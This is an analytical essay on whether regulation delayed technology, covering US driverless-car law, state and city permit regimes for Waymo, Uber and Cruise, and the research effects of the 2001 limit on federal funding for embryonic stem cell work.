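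That distance was far too short to measure a death rate. American drivers have about 1.3 deaths for every 100 million miles. If a fleet had exactly that death rate, r, the chance that it would drive n miles without a death would be about e^(−rn), which falls below 5 percent when n is about 3/r, or 230 million miles. A company would therefore have to drive roughly that far without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its cars killed fewer people per mile than the average driver. Serious injuries are more common, so researchers can compare them sooner, but senators would still have learned little about a car driving alone from 10 million miles with a person ready to intervene.

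The number of cars matters even more to the claim about deaths. Waymo's cars have driven 300 million miles, and at the national rate, human drivers would have had about four deaths over that distance. Preventing even 1 percent of the country's 40,000 annual road deaths would take about 30 billion driverless miles a year, assuming the cars never had a fatal crash. That is about 100 times the distance Waymo's cars have driven in total. If each taxi covered 60,000 miles a year, it would take around 500,000 taxis. No company was close to building such a fleet in 2018, and Waymo still has fewer than a hundredth as many.

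Frazier and Thierer could make a better argument about the future. If driverless cars one day prevent half of all road deaths, and a law in 2018 would have brought that day forward by a year, then about 20,000 more people would die without the law. Nearly all of those deaths would come long after 2024, once the cars were common. The argument still depends on whether the bills would have sped up the industry, and it would fail if the industry later made up the lost year.

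The bills would have helped most with cars that lack steering wheels and pedals, because they would have raised the limit on exemptions. A higher limit would have made little difference in 2018, when nobody was ready to build even 2,500 driverless taxis a year. It might later have let Cruise plan a factory around the Origin with more confidence. The December 2018 draft's deadlines for new standards might have helped more, since NHTSA did not drop the brake pedal requirement until 2026. Earlier standards could have brought Zoox's paid service forward by some months, perhaps more.

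Frazier and Thierer's defense of preemption weakens their own case. They dismiss opponents' fears because the bills were limited to the design, construction and performance of the cars, and states would have stayed free to regulate road safety much as before. If that is right, a hostile state would still have had many ways to keep driverless taxis out, and the bills would have opened fewer places to them than the essay's claim about lives requires. They do say that the bills should have gone further, but a stronger preemption clause would have had even more trouble in the Senate.

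Meanwhile, many companies dropped out because of cost and engineering problems, and a federal law would not have made the software easier to write or the cars cheaper to run. Uber sold its driverless car unit in 2020, and Lyft sold its own in 2021. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint venture, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford said that profitable driverless cars in large numbers were still a long way off, and it moved its spending to systems that assist human drivers. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, because of the time and money needed to expand it.

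Waymo worked under the same federal law as these companies, so the law cannot explain why Waymo survived and they did not. The law could still have slowed every company by a similar amount, which comparing them would not reveal. Frazier and Thierer therefore also compare the United States with China, which has a national policy for driverless cars and lets cities experiment within it. They say China has caught up and more than 20 percent of the cars sold there by 2030 will be driverless. But the 2030 figure is a forecast, and China also treats driverless cars as a strategic industry and supports them in ways other than a single set of rules.

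The Eno Center's conclusion is more modest and fits the evidence better. Citing Waymo's expansion, it says the lack of a law is "not entirely prohibitive of the industry's growth", which allows for some delay. If Congress had passed AV START in 2018, vehicles like Zoox's would probably have entered service somewhat earlier, and driverless cars would perhaps be operating in a few more cities by now. The number of people killed in crashes by 2024 would probably have hardly changed.

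A national law might matter more for trucks than for taxis. A taxi company can start in cities that welcome it, but a freight company needs permission from every state along its route, and one refusal can make the route useless. The 2026 transport package left out driverless taxis but contained rules for driverless trucks, including a power for federal regulators to override stricter state laws.

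## Driverless cars under differing state and city rules

When rules differ from place to place, firms can develop where the rules are favorable and then press other places to change theirs, as Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues describe in *The Future of AI Is in the States*. They also note that a firm facing a patchwork of rules has to learn each set, pay to comply with it, and reassure investors who doubt that the firm can expand. But the firm also gets more places to experiment, and it can bargain for lenient terms with states that want its business.

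Driverless taxi companies have mostly started in welcoming states, such as Arizona and Texas, and later approached more reluctant places with lobbyists and safety statistics. California is the exception, with some of the strictest permit rules in the country and Waymo's largest market.

### Arizona and Texas

In 2015 Governor Doug Ducey ordered Arizona's agencies to support the testing of self-driving cars. The state required no special permit or regular reports. More than a dozen companies have tested there, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Why We Need Self-Driving Technology and How We Can Get It Faster*. In 2017 Texas passed a law that allowed driverless cars on the road if they were insured, recorded data and could obey traffic law, and that barred cities from adding their own rules.

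Uber quickly made use of the difference. On December 14, 2016, it began picking up passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, each with an employee at the wheel. It did not have the testing permit that California required, which cost $150 and which about 20 companies already had. Uber argued that the law did not cover its cars because they could not drive without a person watching them. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagreed, and a week later it revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The next day Uber put the cars on trucks to Arizona, where Ducey publicly welcomed them. They were carrying passengers in Tempe, near Phoenix, by February 2017.

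The dispute kept those cars off the road for about two months, while Uber continued testing in Pittsburgh. The dispute moved the work but hardly changed its pace. It is also a poor example of heavy regulation driving a company away, since Uber could have stayed by paying $150 and agreeing to report crashes and the times its drivers had to take over. Uber applied for the California permit in March 2017 and got it.

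Waymo also began in Arizona, launching its driverless taxis in Phoenix in 2020 and only later competing with Uber and Lyft in California (Police1). Self-driving trucks went to Texas for the same reason. California did not allow companies to test heavy self-driving trucks until April 2026 (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). By then the truck company Aurora had been hauling freight between Dallas and Houston for about a year.

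Texas now has stricter rules as well. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (July 2026) lists it with California among the early markets that recently adopted formal policies. Texas wrote its detailed rules after companies had begun carrying passengers, so the companies did not have to wait for the rules before starting service.

### California's permits

A driverless car company in California needs one permit to test with a driver, another to test without one, and a third to offer the service to the public. Under the April 2026 rules, it must drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage before it moves on. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately decides whether the company may carry paying passengers, and where.

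Few companies complete California's permit process. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, down from a high of 58, and six have received permits to test without one. Waymo is the only company with a permit to deploy driverless cars.

Waymo has grown under these rules, according to the commission's data. It gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month in the state and 50 percent more than in September 2025. Growth during the year was uneven. Hubbard calculates that Waymo's weekly rides fell from about 330,000 in April to 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September. The third quarter's total of 4.08 million was 3 percent below the second quarter's. The summer dip coincided with a period when Waymo kept its cars off freeways after some had driven into construction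 zones.

The permits do delay deployment. Waymo submitted a filing to the CPUC for approval on January 28, 2026 and revised it in May. The CPUC (2026) approved it on August 14, allowing Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. The process took six and a half months, although Waymo's own revision accounts for some of that. Waymo opened in San Diego on September 1, little more than two weeks after the approval, which suggests that the cars were nearly ready and the company was waiting for the state.

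Even so, San Francisco and Los Angeles had about half of Waymo's cars in September, roughly four times as many as Phoenix. California has far more people than Arizona, and Waymo has its headquarters there, so the comparison does not prove that strict rules help. But California's permit process, which is demanding but ends in a decision, has kept out fewer driverless taxis than the unfinished rules in Washington, DC.

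### Washington, DC

Washington, DC, was one of the first places in the country to legalize self-driving cars. In 2012 Google gave two local lawmakers a ride in a prototype, and one of them thought such cars might be normal within a few years, according to The 51st's *What's the deal with self-driving cars in D.C.?*. In 2020 the city council told the District Department of Transportation to set up a permit system for testing and to report by October 2022 on how the city could safely allow commercial service.

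The department published draft testing rules in January 2022 and never finished them. Masley, in *What's blocking Waymo in DC and how can we fix it?*, found that in July 2024 the department was still trying to hire a consultant to help develop a regulatory framework. By then companies had begun testing, and the council responded with temporary laws, later made permanent, that prohibited driverless testing until the permit system existed.

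Officials blamed a 2025 spending freeze for the missing report, but that does not explain why they had not finished it in 2023 or 2024. Stephanie Dock, who manages the department's program, gave a better explanation at a 2025 panel. She said the department has to write formal rules before it can issue permits, and the industry was changing faster than the department could write them. Masley, who wants the city to legalize Waymo, found no strong evidence that the staff opposed the technology.

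The late report also held up legislation. Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transportation committee, refused to hold hearings on any driverless car bill until the department had finished it, so a bill from July 2025 sat in committee. The department released the report in April 2026. Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* says that most of the report was finished in 2024.

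On May 1, 2026, Allen and two colleagues introduced a bill with demanding conditions:

- 250,000 miles of test driving within the District, five times what California requires at each stage
- $6 million in fees for a three-year permit, and a tax of 15 cents a mile
- a limit of 200 cars, which the department could later raise
- no paid rides before January 1, 2028

Sidley thinks the cost might keep companies out, though a large company could probably have borne it. A company running all 200 cars would have paid $10,000 per car each year in permit fees, plus $9,000 in tax on a car that drove 60,000 miles. Waymo's California cars each give about 170 rides a week, and at that rate the charges come to a little over $2 a ride. A startup with 20 cars would have paid about $12 a ride. The limit on cars and the wait until 2028 would have restricted Waymo more than the charges.

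At a hearing on July 13, companies and business groups supported the bill but objected to the tax, the limit and the delay. Unions and ride-hail drivers opposed it over safety and jobs (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026, *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns*). Allen's revised version gave drivers the right to bargain collectively and set the limit at 200 cars per operator (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). Allen's own committee rejected the bill on November 12 (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

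Waymo had made the usual preparations. It had tested in the District with people at the wheel since April 2024, spent more on lobbying, and persuaded 1,500 residents to contact city hall. It had also said it would be ready to carry passengers in 2026 if the law allowed. The District has therefore delayed deployment by at least some months, and by much longer if the next council does not take up the question. If the department had finished its testing rules in 2022, Waymo could have applied to test without a driver years ago. But its cars were not driving themselves in the District in 2022, so not all four years count as lost service.

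### New York

An old New York traffic law requires anyone operating a motor vehicle to keep at least one hand on the steering wheel while it is moving (FindLaw, *Control of steering mechanism*). In 2017 no other state had such a rule, according to Government Technology. Legislators wrote it for human drivers, but it also stops companies from removing the driver unless the state makes an exception.

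In 2017 New York made a narrow exception to the rule for one year of testing. *New York approves one-year autonomous vehicle pilot program* (FleetOwner) lists the conditions as a licensed driver in the car, state police supervision and at least $5 million of insurance. A third of the way through the year, only Audi had signed up.

In her January 2026 budget, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies apply to run driverless taxis outside New York City, in places that chose to take part, for a $1 million fee. She withdrew the plan on February 19 after talks with interested groups and legislators, according to Bloomberg's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). Labor unions, safety advocates and a drivers' group that Uber supports had all opposed it.

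Waymo had tested eight cars in New York City with people at the wheel, under a city permit that expired on March 31. Zipper (2026), in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*, wrote that Mayor Zohran Mamdani showed no eagerness to revive it. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, names the taxi lobby, the mayor and the unions as opponents of Waymo.

No company may run a driverless service anywhere in New York State, according to Jefferson (2026), *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo spent $1.1 million on lobbying in New York in the first half of 2026. Uber spent $10.3 million, mostly on a change to car insurance law that it largely won. Jefferson (2026), *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, links the companies' results to their spending, but the comparison is suggestive at most because they wanted different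 things and faced different opponents. In September, a Waymo-funded group called A Better Road Forward began campaigning for driverless cars, with a former state motor vehicles commissioner and a former speaker of the city council on its advisory board.

The industry does not uniformly oppose regulation, and some of the differences among state and city rules exist because competitors lobbied for them. Axios reports that Uber is asking states to require mixed networks of driverless taxis and human drivers, because it wants to keep Waymo from getting too far ahead.

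### A crash, then a clampdown

Light regulation might slow a technology if it allows a bad crash that leads the public to demand strict rules. Driverless cars have had two crashes serious enough to test this.

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with an employee behind the wheel killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars*, the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle, and could not predict her path. The car's automatic braking was off. Federal investigators mainly blamed the inattentive employee and Uber's poor safety culture, but also listed Arizona's weak oversight as a contributing cause. The crash is therefore fair evidence that light regulation can make an accident more likely.

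Uber stopped testing everywhere, and eight days later Ducey suspended its permission to test in Arizona. In May Uber closed its Arizona operation and laid off about 300 people. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, after a nine-month gap. The crash had little effect on other developers. Arizona did not write stricter rules for them, and Waymo began charging passengers near Phoenix the same month Uber resumed testing. The five Democratic senators had already signed their objections to the federal bill a few days before the crash.

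The Cruise crash happened under California's strict rules. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the taxi braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, traveling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

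The DMV also accused Cruise of concealing the car's second movement. It said that at a meeting the next day, Cruise showed officials a video that ended at the first stop and did not tell them that the car had moved again. Cruise said that it had shown officials the full video. The DMV learned about the second movement from another agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on the grounds that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a driver, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). CalMatters (2023) reported that the utilities commission then suspended Cruise's passenger service.

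This crash was not fatal, although the Eno Center for Transportation has described it that way. The DMV's order refers only to injuries, and Smart Cities Dive reported that the pedestrian suffered traumatic injuries.

California's suspension order applied only in that state, but within days Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, and it soon announced large layoffs, according to the California Globe. General Motors gave up on Cruise's taxis about a year later, citing the cost. By then the suspension had already taken away Cruise's main market and much of its credibility. Cruise might have survived if it had given a full account of the crash, since the DMV listed the incomplete account as a separate reason for the suspension.

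Waymo kept its permits and expanded in Los Angeles the next year. Neither Arizona nor California punished the whole industry, so their clampdowns removed a competitor but left the market open. That may still have slowed the technology a little, because Waymo lost rivals who might have pushed it to move faster. A crash caused by the leading company could have wider effects, since it has most of the cars.

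California's limits on Waymo in November 2026 are a small test of whether a state can slow a frontier technology. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV restricted Waymo's permit to prohibit driverless operation on freeways, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to freeways, and the DMV has given no date.

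The order still allows Waymo to carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel, so it can keep working on the problem. But Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13 Waymo service areas and Potter counts 15, but both name the same five with freeway rides, including San Francisco and Los Angeles. Murga (2026) reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that some San Diego officials have used the order to argue for more local control.

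The earlier freeway pause gives a rough idea of the effect on ridership. Waymo's weekly California rides in July and August were 13 percent below their April peak. Part of that drop was probably seasonal, but it also doesn't count the growth that would otherwise have happened. A similar loss now would be about 45,000 rides a week, which matters to Waymo but is far from a shutdown. California could respond this narrowly because its permit system lets the DMV restrict one kind of driving. Arizona had no such permit in 2018, and Ducey suspended all of Uber's testing in the state.

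### How much of the country is closed

No state keeps a list of places where driverless taxis are legal, and the law is unclear in many of them, but Census population figures still allow an estimate. New York and Washington, DC, are clearly closed to them. Axios names seven more states where driverless car bills have failed: Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia, Washington and Illinois.

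| Places | People | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| New York state and Washington, DC | 21 million | 6% |
| Seven states where bills failed | 52 million | 15% |
| The 15 metropolitan areas with some Waymo service | 76 million | 22% |
| Everywhere else | 193 million | 57% |

The closed share is therefore between 6 and 21 percent. The upper figure is probably too high, because a failed bill leaves the old law in place, which does not always prohibit driverless cars. But the upper figure also omits some closed places, such as Massachusetts, which has allowed only testing with a person in the car and would add 2 percentage points.

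The closed share is larger when measured by taxi rides instead of population. New York City has about 2.5 percent of the country's people, but its taxis and ride-hail drivers make nearly 300 million trips a year. If Americans take about 3.5 billion such rides annually, the city has about 8 percent of the market. Adding the rest of the state and Washington, D.C. brings the clearly closed share to about a tenth, and the seven other states could bring it to a quarter.

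More than half of Americans live in places that are neither on the closed list nor in a metropolitan area with Waymo service. Waymo still has far too few cars for all the places that would accept them, so a car it cannot send to New York goes to Denver or Tampa instead. The closed cities have therefore changed where the cars operate more than how many there are. This will become less true as the fleet grows. Hubbard found that 47.9 percent of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter were driven without a passenger, up from 41.1 percent in the second, possibly because the company is adding cars faster than riders. If so, a dense city like New York would be worth more to it than another suburb of Los Angeles.

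### Whether development slowed

The closed markets have clearly delayed service in New York and Washington, but that does not show that they delayed the technology itself. Comparing states would not show whether they did, because Waymo uses much the same software everywhere. An improvement made in Phoenix reaches San Francisco too, so a difference-in-differences study of Arizona and California would find no gap even if the patchwork of rules had slowed progress in both.

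Company records would provide the most direct evidence. They would need to show that a version of the software met the company's own safety standard long before a state let it run without a driver, and that engineers needed the driverless miles they missed in between to solve the next problem. Driving in snow could be such a problem, since several of the reluctant states have hard winters. But New York and the District let Waymo drive with a person at the wheel, which is enough to record how the sensors perform in bad weather, and Colorado, which also has snow, allows the full service.

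Waymo's value has risen since Hochul withdrew the New York plan in February, which suggests that investors don't think differing state and city rules threaten the business, even when those rules close a large market. Its value might have risen more if New York had opened.

The effect on smaller companies is harder to dismiss. Mallinson and colleagues cite research finding that more people start businesses when rules vary less from place to place. The number of companies with permits to test in California fell from 58 to 36, which is consistent with that finding, but could also be because many firms ran out of money or could not make the software work. Interviewing the founders who left, or comparing when they left with when states made their decisions, could help distinguish these explanations. If differing rules drove out companies with better ideas than Waymo's, they have slowed development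 in a way that counts of Waymo's cities or rides would not show.

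## The 2001 limit on funding for embryonic stem cells

Withholding federal money from human embryonic stem cell research had an effect on development that is easier to measure than the effect of Congress withholding rules for driverless cars. Scientists publish their results, so economists could count American papers and compare them with foreign papers and with papers in a field the policy didn't restrict. They disagree about how much harm the policy did, but they agree that American research was behind for a few years and then caught up.

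### The cells and who paid for them

Most cells in the body do one job, but stem cells have not yet specialized. Stem cells in adult tissue, such as bone marrow, can produce only some kinds of cell, while those in an early embryo can become any of the body's more than 200 kinds. Researchers therefore hoped to use embryonic stem cells to grow replacement tissue for patients with diabetes, Parkinson's disease or spinal injuries. Scientists obtain these cells from an embryo about five days old, destroying the embryo in the process. The cells can keep dividing in the laboratory for months or years, and biologists call such a population a cell line.

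James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin announced the first human embryonic stem cell lines in November 1998, using embryos that couples had donated after fertility treatment. A team at Johns Hopkins University announced similar cells from fetal tissue at the same time. Geron, a biotechnology company, paid for both projects. The government could not, because the Dickey Amendment, which Congress had attached to its annual health spending bill since 1996, bars federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*, the government spent nothing on research with human embryonic stem cells before August 2001.

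The government had already withheld money from a related field, in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize eggs outside the body. In the late 1970s, federal rules required an ethics board to review any federally funded IVF study. The board judged such research acceptable in 1979, but the health department let it dissolve in 1980 and never appointed another, so the department could not fund any IVF research until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. The treatment still spread through private clinics, which had an estimated 400,000 embryos in storage by 2004. A House committee complained in 1993 that the missing board had "hobbled" the research and had left it to a private sector without clear guidelines.

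### What changed in August 2001

After Thomson's discovery, the Clinton administration's lawyers concluded that the Dickey Amendment covered the destruction of embryos but not later work on the cells. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, could therefore pay for research on cell lines that others had derived with private money. It published guidelines in August 2000 and set a deadline of March 15, 2001, for applications. The Bush administration took office in January 2001 and postponed the first review meeting, so the NIH made no grants under those guidelines.

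On August 9, 2001, President Bush announced that the NIH could fund research on existing embryonic stem cell lines but not on new ones. This was the first federal funding for research on these cells. State and local governments and private funders could still pay for anything that state law allowed. Scientists had expected the broader Clinton policy, and studies of the limit mostly try to measure what happened relative to that expectation.

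The NIH listed 78 eligible lines, but only 21 were available and usable. Most of the eligible lines had grown on mouse cells and picked up contamination, which made them poor candidates for treating patients. Scientists with federal grants who also wanted to use newer lines had to keep the two kinds of work physically separate, which often meant building a second laboratory. In 2005 the government spent roughly $550 million on stem cell research, of which about $24 million went to human embryonic stem cells.

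President Obama revoked the limit on March 9, 2009. By January 2013, federally funded scientists could choose from 200 lines. The Dickey Amendment remained in force, so deriving a new line still required nonfederal money.

### A shortfall in citations

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how far American stem cell research fell behind. They used RNA interference, a way of switching off individual genes, as a benchmark for American science in general. American scientists had pioneered it in 1998, scientists considered it about as important as embryonic stem cells, and no funding limit applied to it.

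They took 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells from a list the NIH compiled in June 2001, and 51 early papers on RNA interference from a list by Ambion, a company that sold products for that research. They counted the citations to each paper in each year from 1996 to 2007 and recorded whether the citing paper's main contact author worked in the United States. Scientists usually cite the work they build on, so a drop in American citations suggests that Americans were doing less of the follow-up research.

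Their estimate is a ratio of ratios:

effect = (change in US ÷ foreign citations of stem cell papers) ÷ (change in US ÷ foreign citations of RNA interference papers)

Suppose American and foreign scientists each cited the stem cell papers 100 times a year before the policy. Afterward, foreign citations rise to 200 and American ones fall to 80, or 40 percent of the foreign count. If Americans still cite RNA interference papers as often as foreigners do, the effect is 0.4 divided by 1, which puts American stem cell citations 60 percent below expectation. This is a difference-in-differences estimate, and dividing by the RNA interference ratio removes changes that affected American biology in general. Furman and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression that also accounted for each paper's age and popularity.

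They repeated the calculation with two other comparison groups: papers that appeared next to the stem cell papers in the same journals, and papers on animal and adult stem cells.

| Comparison group | 2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | 51% below | 59% below | 29% below |
| Neighboring papers in the same journals | 37% below | 46% below | 23% below |
| Other stem cells | 28% below (not significant) | 36% below | 5% above (not significant) |

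Furman and colleagues estimate that American research output fell 35 to 40 percent below expectation, with most of the shortfall in 2001 to 2003. In 2003, the worst year, output was 40 percent of the level implied by the comparison with RNA interference. By 2007 the estimated shortfall was 21 percent, but the margin of error included zero.

Scientists at the 25 leading American research universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those at other institutions recovered only partly. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 and then returned to normal, but papers by all-American teams fell much further. Scientists at rich universities or with foreign partners could find other funding and cell lines more easily than the rest.

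The timing raises a problem for this explanation. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so few papers from 2001 can reflect an announcement made that August. They attribute the drop that year to uncertainty after the 2000 election. Some scientists probably did wait to see what the new president would do, but American laboratories had never had federal grants for this work, so it is surprising that output halved so quickly. The yearly estimates from before the policy also vary widely. In 1999, when nobody was expecting a limit, the American figure was 36 percent below the comparison.

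The results for other stem cells are also puzzling. Furman and colleagues distrust this comparison because scientists could easily switch from embryonic cells to other kinds. But switching would have raised American output in the comparison group and made the gap look larger, and the gap is smaller than in the main estimate. The policy may have discouraged American stem cell research in general. Alternatively, Americans may have done unusually well in RNA interference for reasons unrelated to the policy, in which case the main estimate exaggerates the loss.

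### No shortfall in the count of papers

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues counted papers instead of citations. They searched Scopus, a large database of scientific journals, and found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published by 2010. They compared these with about 78,000 papers on other stem cells and 13,813 on RNA interference. For every paper, they recorded each country where an author worked.

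Americans contributed to 34 percent of the papers on embryonic stem cells, 34 percent of those on RNA interference, and 31 percent of those on other stem cell research (29 percent if the count starts in 1999). Vakili and colleagues conclude that, after a brief lag in the early 2000s, the limit had no significant effect on the total amount of American research.

The study did find that research shifted toward the states that funded it early. It compared five American states that began funding the research in 2005 or 2006, two that began in 2007 or 2008, and the rest, which did not fund it. Output followed similar trends in all three groups until about 2007, then rose steeply in the five early states and fell in the states that did not fund the research. California produced 30 percent of the American papers and Massachusetts 12 percent.

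American scientists also worked more with partners abroad, who contributed to nearly 30 percent of their papers. In this field Americans wrote 3.9 times as many papers with colleagues in permissive countries as with colleagues in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times as many in the two comparison fields. Interviewees in China, India and Brazil told the researcher Dominique McMahon that American reluctance had given their countries a chance to make a difference in the field.

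The same figures suggest that a ban slows research within a country much more than withholding public money does. Vakili and colleagues classify ten countries as restrictive, most of which made at least some of the research illegal. Those countries produced 11 percent of the embryonic stem cell papers, against 28 percent of the papers on other stem cells since 1999 and 25 percent of those on RNA interference. Their share of embryonic stem cell papers was less than half of what one would expect, while the American share was normal. The classification is debatable, since Furman and colleagues count Japan as permissive, but without Japan the other nine still have less than half their expected share. Besides the laws, national attitudes to embryo research probably explain some of the gap.

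### Why the studies disagree

The two studies cover different periods. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the first five years after Thomson's discovery. If Americans wrote 14 of them and would have written 34 without the policy, the difference is 20 papers. That is 59 percent of the papers Americans would have written in those years, but only about 1 percent of the 1,847 papers that Vakili and colleagues counted in all. Even if Furman and colleagues measured the early drop perfectly, a total for the whole period could not reveal it.

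The studies also count different things. Many papers that cite an early discovery do not use the cells, and may instead be reviews or reports of work on mice. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) counted only papers that reported original experiments with the cells. By its count, Americans led 41.2 percent of the work from 2002 to 2006 and 41.6 percent from 2007 to 2011. The American share was already 45 percent in 2003, the year that looks worst in the citation study, although this was 14 of only 31 papers.

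Löser and colleagues object to comparing embryonic stem cell research with RNA interference because any competent molecular biology laboratory could take up RNA interference. Embryonic stem cells were scarce, hard to keep alive, and required special training. Work on them would have spread more slowly than RNA interference under any policy. But these difficulties alone do not explain why American researchers fell behind researchers abroad who faced them too.

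Vakili and colleagues' comparison may understate the limit's effect, because it treats an average American share as normal. Americans had made the key discovery, and a country that starts a field often has more than its usual share at first. A newer technique, which turns adult cells into something like embryonic ones, may show what an unrestricted start looks like. Löser and colleagues found that Americans led 67 percent of papers on that technique in 2008 and 49 percent in 2011, compared with 41 percent of papers on embryonic cells. Americans might have had a larger share of embryonic stem cell research too if federal money had been available for new lines from the beginning.

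The early drop was probably real, since even Vakili and colleagues find a lag in the early 2000s, but it was probably smaller than the 59 percent estimated by comparison with RNA interference. By the end of the decade, American research on embryonic stem cells was about as strong as American research in neighboring fields, though perhaps short of the lead it could have had.

### New cell lines

The 2001 limit should have hurt research on deriving new stem cell lines most. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) sorted 993 papers from 1998 to 2008 into three subjects: deriving new lines, turning the cells into specialized tissue, and medical uses. The American share of papers on deriving lines fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 14 percent in 2002–2005, then recovered to 27 percent in 2006–2008. The American share of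 papers on specialized tissue rose from 25 to 32 percent between the first two periods.

The pattern fits the policy, but the numbers are very small. Americans took part in two papers on deriving stem cell lines in the first period, five in the second and 30 in the third. If their share in the second period had matched their share of the whole field, they would have written about 11, so the measured loss is roughly six papers. Four of the five had foreign co-authors. Over the decade, 70 percent of American papers on deriving lines had foreign co-authors, compared with 37 percent of those on specialized tissue. The foreign partners tended to work in countries with looser rules.

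Moon and Cho attribute the fall to Bush's ban on federal money for deriving lines, but the Dickey Amendment had prohibited such funding since 1996, and the Clinton guidelines would have left that prohibition in place. The 2001 policy instead barred scientists from using new lines in federally funded projects, which gave laboratories less reason to derive them. Under the Clinton plan, a laboratory that derived a new line with private money could have shared it with every federally funded scientist in the country.

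The shortage of lines may also have mattered less than scientists feared. Researchers around the world did most of their work with a few old lines, especially two that Thomson's team had derived in 1998 and that American scientists could use with federal money. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* questions the scientific basis for blaming this habit on American policy, as many people did, and Löser and colleagues report that scientists favored the same lines whatever their own country's policy was. Using a line that others have already studied lets a laboratory compare its results with theirs, so scientists in much of the field would have chosen the old lines anyway.

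### An upper bound on the loss

These estimates give a rough limit on how much research the policy could have prevented worldwide. In the simplest calculation, which uses Furman and colleagues' headline figure, three years at about 37 percent below expectation add up to a loss of 1.1 years of American output. If Americans do about a third of the world's research in the field, that is 0.4 years of world output.

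That is a middle estimate, because the yearly figures behind the headline imply a larger loss. American output was 51, 57 and 60 percent below expectation in 2001, 2002 and 2003, a total loss of 1.7 years of expected American output. Smaller gaps from 2004 to 2007 bring the total to 2.8 years. If Americans would otherwise have done a third of the world's research, the loss is 0.9 years of world output. If they would have done half, a larger share than any of these studies counted, it is 1.4 years.

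A loss of 1.4 years of output over seven years is therefore a reasonable upper bound. It assumes that RNA interference is the right comparison, that the policy caused the whole gap, and that no foreign laboratory did any of the work Americans left undone. The last assumption is certainly too strong, since foreign laboratories expanded partly because Americans held back. Their growth makes the American shortfall look bigger but reduces the world's loss.

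The field as a whole was also growing so quickly that it could soon make up the lost output. Löser and colleagues counted 14 American papers in 2003, 41 in 2004 and 49 in 2005. Furman and colleagues' estimates for those years imply that about 60 more American papers would have appeared without the policy. By 2011 scientists worldwide were publishing 430 papers a year, or 60 about every seven weeks. Still, the early papers may have mattered more than later ones, since other scientists would have built on them, and some discoveries may have come a year or more late.

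### Who replaced the federal money

Private donors and foreign partners were the first to help make up for the limit on federal funding. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 donors had given it about $50 million. Cornell, Stanford, Johns Hopkins and several other institutions each received private pledges of more than $10 million. Furman and colleagues estimate, from publicly announced pledges and spending by companies such as Geron, that private funding in the years after 2001 was about as large as public funding.

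In November 2004 Californians approved Proposition 71, which authorized $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research, but no state paid out research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005. By 2007 scientists had received only a fraction of what the states had authorized. American research had started to recover in 2004, so state money cannot have caused the first part of the recovery, but it probably explains much of the later growth. States provided $250 million for the field in 2007, according to Vakili and colleagues, while the NIH spent $88 million on it in the 2008 budget year.

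This replacement had drawbacks. Laboratories spent money on duplicate rooms and equipment that they could have spent on experiments. Scientists in states that paid nothing fell behind, as did many at less wealthy universities. Furman and colleagues also warn that donors could fill the gap partly because the field was small. A few rich universities and their supporters could match the $24 million a year that the federal government spent on it, but not the $5.5 billion a year that the NIH was spending on cancer research by 2008.

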